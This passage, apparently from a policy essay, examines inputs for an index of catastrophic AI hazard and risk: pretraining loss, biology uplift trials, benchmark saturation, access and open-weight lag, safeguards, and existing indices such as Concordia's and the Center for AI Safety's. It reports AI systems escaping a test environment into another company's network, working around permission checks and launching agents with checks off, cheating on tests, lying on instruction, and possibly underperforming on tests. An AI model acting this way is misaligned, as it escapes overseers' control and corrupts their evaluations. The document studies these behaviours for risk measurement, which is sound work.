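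Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but objects that it misses much of what makes models capable. The strongest evidence for his objection is in OpenAI's own figures, which this table shows alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
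| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that most of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning. The same thing happened at Anthropic, where three successive versions of Claude Sonnet scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 with the same loss of 0.279.

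The relationship between loss and capability also changes over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. The Epoch Capabilities Index didn't speed up nearly as much, so a 0.01 fall in loss can't have meant the same gain in capability throughout. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Without such predictions, a regulator can't tell at what loss a model would become dangerous.

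A limit on pre-training perplexity would be easy to game, because developers would only have to make the loss look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtle change to the training data or argue with the developer over whether it counted as cheating. Kaplan adds that customers don't pay for low loss, so making it worse costs a company almost nothing. To look weaker on a capability index, by contrast, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

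Checking is hard for now. OpenAI measured its loss on its own unpublished code, and Anthropic's figures, from 0.313 for the first Claude to 0.225 for its latest internal model, aren't on the same scale as OpenAI's. The way a developer splits text into tokens also affects the result. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this by building a shared test set.

Kaplan's remaining worry is that a limit would lead labs to train small pretrained models with very heavy reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. Anthropic scored four models from the same generation for misaligned behaviour, and those with larger pretrained bases scored lower, and so better, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing it was being tested.

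Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit because it would slow development somewhat and labs could improve the standard later. They may be right, but a measure that helps slow a whole industry can still be a poor input for ranking systems, and loss puts o3 in the wrong place relative to GPT-4.5. Kaplan would put loss to what seems a better use, keeping it as an early warning alongside a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI research AI does.

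### Biology tests and help in the laboratory

General scores can't show whether a system has the specific skills that make a catastrophe possible. Hazard-specific tests are meant to measure those skills, and AI outscored human experts on some of these tests in 2025. Götting and colleagues' *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology labs. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and beat 94% of the experts.

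A score like that suggests that o3 could turn a beginner into a competent virologist. A human uplift trial tests this more directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 7% of the internet group, and the difference was not significant.

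The models may still have helped. The percentages represent four people and five people, and a trial with such low success rates would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

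Still, the test scores alone would probably have led anyone to expect a bigger effect. A written test includes the question, whereas a novice whose cells have died may not know what to ask or which details to mention. Knowing the correct answer also doesn't give someone the manual skill to carry it out, and a mistake at one step can ruin the rest. If a novice has a 60% chance of completing each of five steps, the chance of finishing the job is about 8%. Raising the chance for each step to 70% raises the chance of finishing to only about 17%. The comparison group also had the internet, which already contains plenty of laboratory advice.

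The trial ran in the summer of 2025, and models have improved a lot since. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, o3 scores 149 and Fable 5.2 scores 179.4, a larger gap than the one between GPT-4o and o3. Newer models may be better at working out what a confused beginner needs to know, so the 2025 result is weak evidence that they are safe. Their higher scores don't show that they would help in a laboratory either, because o3's high score was a poor predictor of how much it would help there.

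A biology test is more useful for ruling systems out than for ranking the ones that do well. A model that can't answer basic virology questions, even after testers have made a serious effort to get its best performance, is unlikely to be much help to anyone working with a virus. Among systems that outscore most experts, one that gets a few more answers right may be no more useful to a novice in a lab.

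### When tests stop separating the strongest systems

Even a good test stops being useful for ranking systems once the best ones get nearly everything right. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't honestly score much above 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting their MMLU results.

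Benchmark saturation hides real differences between models. GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4 by less than 4 points on MMLU but by almost 12 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the gap between o1 and Gemini 3 Pro is about the same size. A hazard index that included MMLU would barely reflect the improvement. The problem is worst at the top of the ranking, where an index of catastrophic potential most needs to be accurate.

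METR's test had the same problem early in 2026. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few tasks that the model couldn't do, even though it had just increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

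*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added much longer tasks, but the times humans need for these are mostly estimates. METR also added tasks that need judgment, such as designing an AI evaluation good enough for METR to use. According to Faisal, no model managed it, though Claude Opus 5.5 came close. Tasks like these can still reveal differences between strong systems. But staff have to score them by hand, so there are only a few, and reasonable scorers may disagree.

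A score can also saturate early because of how an index reports it. o3 answered 44% of the questions on the virology test correctly, which left room for later models to improve. If an index instead used the share of experts each model outscored, o3 would get 94 points out of 100, and a later model that answered twice as many questions correctly could gain at most 6 more.

A saturated test can't rank systems above expert level, but it can still serve as a threshold, since a regulator may only need to know that a system is above that level.

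### Counting the same ability several times

Suppose an index adds up loss, the Epoch score, the time horizon and a biology test, each converted to a scale from 0 to 10. The first three mostly measure general capability, so including all of them adds little evidence and mainly triples the weight of that ability. System A gets 9 on each of the three and 5 for biology, perhaps because its developer removed virology papers from the training data. System B gets 6 on each of the three and 9 for biology. A leads by 32 to 27, but with only one measure of general capability, B would lead by 15 to 14.

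AI benchmarks overlap a lot. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that a single factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' scores across a set of standard benchmarks. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested forecasting methods that first predict a factor like this and then use it to predict how well AI agents will do on particular tasks. That approach makes sense only if the tasks have something in common.

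Loss and capability scores often overlap as well, though not always. Across the ten Anthropic models for which 机器之心 gives both figures, their correlation is −0.98, where −1 would be a perfect linear relationship with scores rising as loss falls. For the seven models from 2026 alone, it's −0.95. But for the four older OpenAI models in the table, it's only 0.08, because reinforcement learning improved some of them while barely changing their loss. Someone who based the index's weights on the overlap at one lab could get them badly wrong for another.

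Hazard-specific scores probably rise with general capability too. Lorica notes that improvements in loss have come with advances in cybersecurity as well as in reasoning and mathematics. A hazard index should not correct for this by subtracting the part of a biology score that general capability predicts, because a system that is excellent at everything is at least as able to help with a pathogen as a specialist with the same biology score.

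A simpler remedy is to base the biology score on the biology test alone. The general capability score is still useful where no good direct test exists, or for flagging a surprisingly low biology score that should be checked again.

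## Access, behaviour and safeguards as inputs

A capability test gives the same result whether a developer posts a model online for anyone to copy or keeps it in-house. The chance of a catastrophe may be very different in the two cases, so an index also has to consider who can use a system, what it can access, how it behaves and what protects people from it. Some of these features belong in a hazard score and others only in a risk score.

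In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) treats capabilities as the hazard. For weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant skills, the event is the release of a weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin admits that the line between hazards and other sources of risk is partly subjective.

A practical rule is to count protections that could fail in the risk score and other features in the hazard score. Customer vetting belongs in the risk score because a dishonest customer might get through. A model's ability to run programs isn't a protection, so it counts towards hazard.

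### Four kinds of access

Developers give people access to models in roughly four ways.

| Access | Who can use the model | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Almost nothing |
| Public interface | Any customer | Monitoring, blocking, bans and withdrawal |
| Restricted release | Approved customers | The same, plus the choice of customers |
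| Internal use only | The developer's staff | Everything, unless someone steals the weights |

Publishing the weights is the only one of these decisions that a developer can't reverse. The UK government's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people can copy the weights, pass them on and run them on private computers that nobody monitors. The institute also lists benefits, such as keeping data private and letting outsiders do safety research, which a hazard index would ignore.

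Two systems with the same weights can deserve different scores if their access and safeguards differ. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is available to everyone and blocks many biology and hacking tasks, while Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the current versions in the same way.

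Fable and Mythos should get the same hazard score when given the same tools, because a thief who copied the weights would have the same model either way. Their risk scores should differ, though it isn't obvious which should be higher. Mythos has weaker safeguards, but Fable has far more users, and Anthropic knows less about those users.

Capability inputs should come from tests run with a model's safeguards off, because safeguards can make a model look less capable than it is. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws and beat Fable 5. Fable 5's safeguards block some work of this kind, so if they were on during the test, they may have lowered its score.

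Access can also change faster than testers can work. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted at the time that Moonshot, another Chinese lab, had launched the model through an interface on October 23, 2026, and promised the weights by November 4. The weights came out on schedule. In August, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls, and let only selected security partners use the model during that time. An index that scored either model by its access on launch day would soon have been wrong. Scoring a model by the widest access its developer has announced would be safer.

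### How long a restriction helps

Restricting access to a model keeps its abilities from attackers only until they can download an equally capable one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this delay using a general capability index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

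The delay may be longer for hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability to compare closed models with GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on that index. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared an earlier Z.ai model with closed ones on both general ability and hacking. The table adds AISI's results and an estimate from Epoch AI in May.

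| Source | Open-weight model | What it measured | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best models since January | General capability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General capability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
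| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General capability | 3 months |

These estimates differ on whether open-weight models are further behind on hacking or on general capability. Epoch AI's two figures suggest the gap is larger for hacking, while CAISI's suggest it is larger for general capability. AISI got different answers for the same model from short tasks and from a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Raschka's figure was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

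Even the longest of these delays is short for a safety measure. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could write complete programs for exploiting security flaws, and gave access only to trusted defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. Anyone could download GLM-5.3 by then, so the defenders' head start had lasted about five months.

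Any credit a risk score gives for restricting access to an AI model should expire when a comparable model becomes downloadable, because an attacker who can't get the first can use the second from anywhere. Giving Mythos Preview credit for restricted access would have been reasonable in May but too generous by October. By contrast, a fence around a chlorine tank still protects the neighbours if a company in another town leaves its own tank unfenced.

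### Models that a public ranking would miss

All these comparisons are between public models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. A ranking of public systems would have left out the unreleased model that led Anthropic's capability index in November.

Outsiders can't misuse an internal model unless they steal it or get help from an employee. Loss of control is still possible, because staff may let a model work on the company's own code and computers. A model can also cause trouble during testing. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into another company's live network.

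An index that covers both misuse and loss of control would need two access scores. For misuse, it makes sense to rank internal use as the safest form of access and downloadable weights as the most dangerous. But an internal model with broad permissions could pose a greater loss-of-control risk than a public chatbot.

An index could include internal models only if developers reported them, possibly in confidence. The chemical security programme showed the risk of a regulator relying on reports it doesn't check. The duty to report should begin when staff start using a model for real work. If it began at release, a developer could use the model internally for months before anyone scored it.

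### Tools, permissions and reach

Booz Allen Hamilton argues that testing a model alone understates the danger, because attackers combine it with other software and tools and give it some freedom to act. The consultancy wants the United States to speed up its cyber defence work, so it has reason to stress the threat. But Ziosi and colleagues also say that a frontier system's capabilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the other systems it works with.

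The Dow index uses process penalties for a similar problem, covering features such as large pumps and poor drainage. For an AI system, a tool that runs programs is roughly comparable to a large pump, and broad permissions are comparable to poor drainage because they let one mistake affect more computers.

Such penalties would be much harder to set for AI. Dow's editors could draw on records of fires, but nobody has comparable records for deciding whether permission to spend money should add 0.2 or 2.

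Permissions are easy to confuse with safeguards. An AI agent is less hazardous if it has no connection to a company's payment system, but requiring it to ask before using a connection is a safeguard and leaves the hazard unchanged. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases of the model working around broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it starting other agents with the checks switched off. These and similar cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. A hazard score should still count everything a system could reach if its permission checks failed.

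The length of unsupervised work mixes hazard and risk in a similar way. How long a task runs and how much computing it may use belong in the hazard score because they affect how much harm a system could do, much as the amount of a dangerous substance in a tank does. Human supervision is a safeguard, so the time between checks belongs in the risk score. Measuring that time in hours can understate how much work goes unchecked, since an agent that works five times as fast as a person does a 40-hour week's work in eight hours.

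Price also affects how many attempts an attacker can afford. AISI estimated that one attempt at a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, $1,000 would cover 11 attempts with Claude, 21 with GLM and 840 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others on average, but a score based on one attempt with each model would not reflect how many more attempts it allows for the same money.

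The number of users belongs in the risk score rather than the hazard score, because having more users doesn't change what any one of them could do with the system. It also needs a sensible scale. Suppose one user in 10 million would attempt a catastrophic attack. The chance of at least one attempt is about 10% with 1 million users, 63% with 10 million, and almost 100% with 100 million. Going from 100 million users to a billion barely changes that chance, but it raises the expected number of attempts from 10 to 100. The number of users is also a criterion in Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act, but nobody has a reliable count of users for models with downloadable weights.

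### How a system behaves

A hazard score for loss of control should include an AI system's tendency to deceive people or exceed its instructions. This tendency resembles chemical instability, since an unstable material can explode without anyone wanting it to. The tendency matters less for misuse, where a person supplies the harmful aim.

Loss of control could happen without anyone changing the model, whereas an attacker has to retrain a model to remove its refusals. Testers should therefore measure the system's behaviour as its developer trained it, with outside protections such as monitors switched off. Honesty counts as part of that behaviour rather than as a safeguard, even if it came from training.

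A single "misalignment" score would hide differences between kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic's automated tests found that Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it was more likely than recent models to knowingly make false statements when instructed to, if the harm seemed low.

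Results also depend on the setting. In Anthropic's tests of harmful requests, Mythos 5.1 did better on the Claude website, where the company adds standing safety instructions, than without them. A customer who builds a product on the same model may write different ones.

The test designer's choice of tasks can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A deceives testers in 2% of ordinary tasks and 12% of tasks where honesty would mean failing, while system B's rates are 4% and 6%. If an index averages over all tasks, A ranks as more hazardous only if honesty would mean failing in more than a quarter of them. To measure catastrophic potential, it would be better to score each system in its worst realistic setting, even if that setting is uncommon.

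Rare behaviour is hard to compare across systems. Testers who saw no violations in 30,000 runs could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.01%. To distinguish a rate of 0.01% from 0.005%, they would need roughly 470,000 runs of each system. A system may also underperform on a test without its output revealing this, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

Bad behaviour can also raise a capability score. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the model broke its instructions. Testers who count answers obtained by cheating overstate the skill they meant to measure. They should record the cheating as behaviour even if they discard those answers.

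### What credit safeguards deserve

Chemical engineers have argued over whether safeguards should lower a hazard score. The case for keeping them separate is even stronger for AI, because a safeguard can be lost when someone copies the model. Anthropic protects Fable 5 with classifiers (AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses), access controls, safety training and later monitoring. If Anthropic published the weights, the safety training would be the only one of these safeguards it could apply to every copy, and AISI says people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

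A downloadable model should get no credit for refusing dangerous requests, even if it refuses every one in testing. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data can lower the hazard score, but it needs no separate credit. If the omission makes the model less able to help with a weapon, a test of the model's ability should show it. Someone could teach the model the missing material later, so testers should try that too.

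Recent open-weight models have had few effective safeguards to credit anyway. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attempts failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so a comparison that favours Claude needs outside support. AISI provides some, since safeguards hardly hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. CAISI was less harsh and called GLM-5.2's safeguards and security mixed.

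A refusal rate is useful for a closed model, but a developer could get a perfect score by making the model refuse everything. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. An index would need refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests to distinguish accurate screening from indiscriminate blocking.

Average refusal rates also don't show how much damage one serious failure could do. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for methods of getting around its hacking safeguards. The scale scores each method on how much ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could find it. The sum of these scores determines a provisional level from 0 to 4, which staff can raise but not lower. A method that gives an attacker no new ability gets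 level 0 whatever its other scores.

Adding the scores still lets a high score on one factor make up for low scores on the others. A method that scores 4 for ability and 0 on everything else gets the same sum as one that scores 1 on all four factors. The power to raise a level helps, but then the result depends on judgment as well as the formula.

The scale's baseline also changes over time. One of Anthropic's examples is a method that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. This would have been serious before anyone knew about the flaw, but the method now gets level 0 because every scanner detects it. That makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but not for tracking safeguards over time.

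All these protections depend on keeping the weights secret. Suppose a closed model's safeguards stop 99% of misuse, and each year there is a 5% chance that someone steals the weights and spreads them. About 6% of the unprotected risk remains, mostly because of theft. Raising the safeguards' success rate to 99.9% would lower that only to about 5%, while halving the chance of theft would lower it to about 3.5%. An index that scored refusals but ignored security would register only the smaller improvement, in safeguards.

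### The candidate inputs

The table brings these inputs together with compute and capability. The chemical counterparts are loose, and the times are rough judgments.

| Input | Score | Scale type | Who can verify it | How fast it goes stale | Nearest chemical counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Hazard, as a first screen | Ratio | Auditors with the developer's records | Months, as training becomes more efficient | Weight of a stored chemical |
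| General capability index | Hazard | Interval, if its model holds | Anyone who can run the public benchmarks | Months | Material factor |
| Biology or hacking test, safeguards off | Hazard | Ordinal as a measure of danger | Testers with an unprotected version | Months, or sooner if systems reach full marks | Toxicity or flammability rating |
| Tools | Hazard | Categories, which experts could rank | Whoever sets up the system, or an auditor | Days | Pumps and compressors |
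| Permissions, assuming checks fail | Hazard | Ordinal | The same | Days | Drainage and spill control |
| Length and computing budget of a task | Hazard | Ratio | Auditors with usage logs | Weeks | Quantity in one vessel |
| Rate of deception or unauthorised action | Hazard, for loss of control | Ratio, within one fixed test | Outside testers | With each new version or set of instructions | Instability rating |
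| Kind of access | Risk | Ordinal, with separate orders for misuse and loss of control | Anyone for public models, auditors for internal ones | Days | Limits on who may buy a chemical |
| Number of users | Risk | Ratio | Auditors for closed models, nobody for downloaded ones | Weeks | Number of sites holding a chemical |
| Time between human checks | Risk | Ratio | Auditors with usage logs | Weeks | Time between an operator's rounds |
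| Refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests | Risk, closed models only | Ratio, within one fixed test | Outside testers | With each update | Automatic shutdown system |
| Resistance to misuse attempts | Risk, closed models only | Ordinal | Outside testers | Overnight, if someone finds a new method | Reliability of a scrubber |
| Security of the weights | Risk, closed models only | Ordinal | Security auditors | A year or less | Fences, locks and guards |

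## AI risk scores that already exist

Several organisations publish scores for AI models or the companies that make them. Most model scores improve with better safeguards, so they are closer to measures of risk than of hazard. Company scores measure how carefully a developer behaves, but a careful developer can still build a very hazardous system.

### Concordia's Risk Index

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, produces the closest thing to a composite index of catastrophic potential. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models from 15 developers and gives each model separate Risk Indices for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

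Each index combines a Capability Score and a Safety Score, both based on benchmarks. In biology, the capability tests include finding mistakes in laboratory protocols and planning cloning experiments, while the safety tests measure how often a model refuses harmful questions. For loss of control, Concordia uses tests such as MASK, which measures honesty under pressure, because a dishonest model might misreport its abilities or actions.

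Combining the two scores can completely change the ranking. One of the simplest indexes that uses both would multiply a system's capability score by the share of safety tests it fails. The three systems in the table are invented.

| System | Capability | Safety | Index | Index with no safety credit for downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, closed | 80 | 90% | 8 | 8 |
| B, closed | 50 | 60% | 20 | 20 |
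| C, downloadable | 70 | 85% | 10.5 | 70 |

The systems rank A, C, B on capability alone and B, C, A on the index. The last column gives C no credit for refusals that its users could remove, which moves C into first place by a wide margin.

Safety scores seem to have had a similar effect on Concordia's real results. In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low Risk Indices in all four domains, but some were among the best at biology. OpenAI's o4-mini was one of four models that beat human experts at troubleshooting protocols, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of two that beat them at cloning scenarios. GPT-5 had the highest model score for understanding DNA and protein sequences, 71.5, compared with 79 for human experts.

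The same two families were the only ones that always scored above 80 on StrongReject, which tests 31 ways of getting around a model's safeguards. If Concordia had ranked models by biological capability alone, several GPT and Claude models would have been near the top. That ranking would be more useful for deciding which models' weights most need protection from theft, while Concordia's is more useful for judging what a member of the public could do with a model through its developer's website.

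Concordia also plots capability against safety and identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. All three invented systems would be on it. A fourth system with a capability of 45 and a safety score of 75% would not, because B is more capable and less safe. Most of the models on Concordia's actual frontier were reasoning models, which scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety.

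The Pareto frontier avoids the most arbitrary choice in the index, which is how much a point of safety is worth relative to a point of capability. But it only gives a shortlist and doesn't rank the models on it. The shortlist can also include both a weak model that refuses nothing and a highly capable one that refuses almost everything.

### How fast did the index rise?

Concordia reported that, over the year before its first report, the highest Risk Index reached by any model rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control.

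These figures track the record high, which can never fall. If one reckless developer released a dangerous model and everyone else improved, the record would still go up. The DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax model families became less risky in cyber offence, biology and chemistry after early spikes. Grok's loss-of-control risk rose sharply, as did Hunyuan's biology risk.

The percentages are also hard to interpret because a percentage increase is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. The best score on WMDP-Cyber, a multiple-choice test of hacking knowledge, went from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year, an increase of 28%. But each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25. Measured from 25, the increase is 44%. Any index that includes such a test has the same problem, so I wouldn't conclude from Concordia's figures that loss-of-control risk grew three times as fast as chemical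 risk.

The choice of tests also affects the scores. Concordia used two benchmarks that measure how often models refuse harmful biology questions. On SciKnowEval, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful prompts, while on SOSBench-Bio only 15% did. A developer whose model did well on the first and badly on the second would prefer an index that left out the second.

Concordia could compare models with human experts on some of the tests. This helps show what a score on a laboratory protocol test means, but it doesn't validate the Risk Index, which also depends on the safety tests and the rule for combining them. And in the 2025 trial with novices, good test scores didn't lead to a clear benefit in the laboratory.

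The 2025 results are too old to rank today's systems, but headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, indicate the trend since then. In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. A single total score would have hidden that difference. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

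The severalfold rise may reflect a change in the scale. Concordia had launched a second version of the platform on July 19, and new tests or a new formula can raise scores without any model becoming more dangerous. If the scale had stayed the same, the rise would be alarming. The best check would be to score the same set of older models with both versions, as DHS could have done with its chemical sites.

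### Shanghai AI Laboratory's zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, which it worked on with Concordia, sorts models into three zones. For each kind of risk, a yellow line marks an early warning and a red line marks an intolerable level. Under the framework, a developer can deploy a model in the green zone as usual, with continued monitoring. If the model is in the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen protections and control deployment, and if it is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

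The laboratory's first assessment, in 2025, covered cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI agents. It put every recent frontier model in the green or yellow zone.

The framework keeps the risks separate, so a model that crossed the red line for biological weapons would stay in the red zone however harmless it was at persuasion. A developer can also learn what to do from a model's zone, but not from a score of 70. But the zones don't show which of two yellow models is worse, so they can't produce much of a ranking when nearly every model is green or yellow. The framework also includes scales for severity and likelihood, according to AI45Lab, and these can have the same problems as any risk matrix.

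*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and several Chinese open-weight models. It updates five of the seven areas, but not the biological and chemical tests or the collusion tests. A profile of GPT-5.2 would therefore have to leave those two areas blank or fill them in from another source.

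For hacking, they used two kinds of test. One sets separate puzzles, in which an AI agent has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The other, which they expanded to 32 environments, tests whether an agent can carry out an attack by itself. On the puzzles, success rose strongly with general reasoning ability. Models could solve easy and moderate ones quickly but consistently failed those that needed long plans. When a first attempt went wrong, they rarely found another approach. (The tests ended in January 2026, a few months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.)

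Because of that correlation, adding a composite score for general capability to a hacking score would count much of the same ability twice. The composite is more useful as a baseline for spotting models that are unusually good at hacking, or unusually unsafe, for their general ability. The laboratory's guiding idea, the "AI-45° Law", is that developers should improve safety and capability equally, moving along a 45-degree line on a chart of one against the other. But a model far up that line could still do enormous harm if someone removed its safeguards.

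A model's behaviour score can change easily. Liu and colleagues found that training a model on data of which only 1% to 5% was flawed could make it dishonest in unrelated areas. A good deception score for a downloadable model could therefore stop applying as soon as someone retrains the model.

They also measured how far one AI model could shift another's opinions, then trained models to resist, which cut the shifts by up to 62%. The same persuasive model would therefore look much less dangerous if it were tested against the resistant models. Persuasion scores are comparable only if every model tries to persuade the same audience.

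### Averages of safety tests

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, publishes a Risk Index with a simpler rule than most. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains that it is the plain average of six tests, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer:

- willingness to answer virology questions that could help with a weapon
- vulnerability to attacks on its safeguards when it acts as an agent
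- overconfidence on difficult academic questions
- lying under pressure, measured by MASK
- deceiving and exploiting others in text-based scenarios
- deliberately harmful actions in text adventure games

In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked as the safest frontier model, with a score of 33.6. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first for general capability but ninth for safety.

Equal weights make overconfidence on an exam count as much as help with a virus. A model that scored the worst possible 100 on virology and 20 on each of the other five tests would average 33.3 and rank as slightly safer than Claude Opus 4.5. None of the six tests measures hacking ability, so it has a weight of zero.

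The index is a reasonable summary of how well-behaved a model is, but it isn't a good guide to catastrophic potential, because most of the tests concern habits that matter in everyday use and one terrible result can have little effect on the average.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, publishes a result for each benchmark. By November 2026, it had reports on 78 models and 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan writes its own tests and keeps the questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

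Despite the tracker's name, its results for chemical and biological misuse measure safeguards, specifically the chance that an attacker gets past a model's protections in one attempt. For chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and about four times as high, 5.7%, for Gemini 4 Neon.

How much that matters depends on how persistent the attacker is. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 95% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. After 200 attempts, the chances would be 94% and almost 100%. A developer might ban the attacker long before then, which a test of single attempts can't take into account. The results also don't measure how useful the answers would be to the attacker.

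### Grading companies

The best-known AI safety ranking, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades companies. It assesses nine of them on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index about twice a year.

Seven outside experts read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in each domain they know about. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the experts' grades to get a score for each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

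| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
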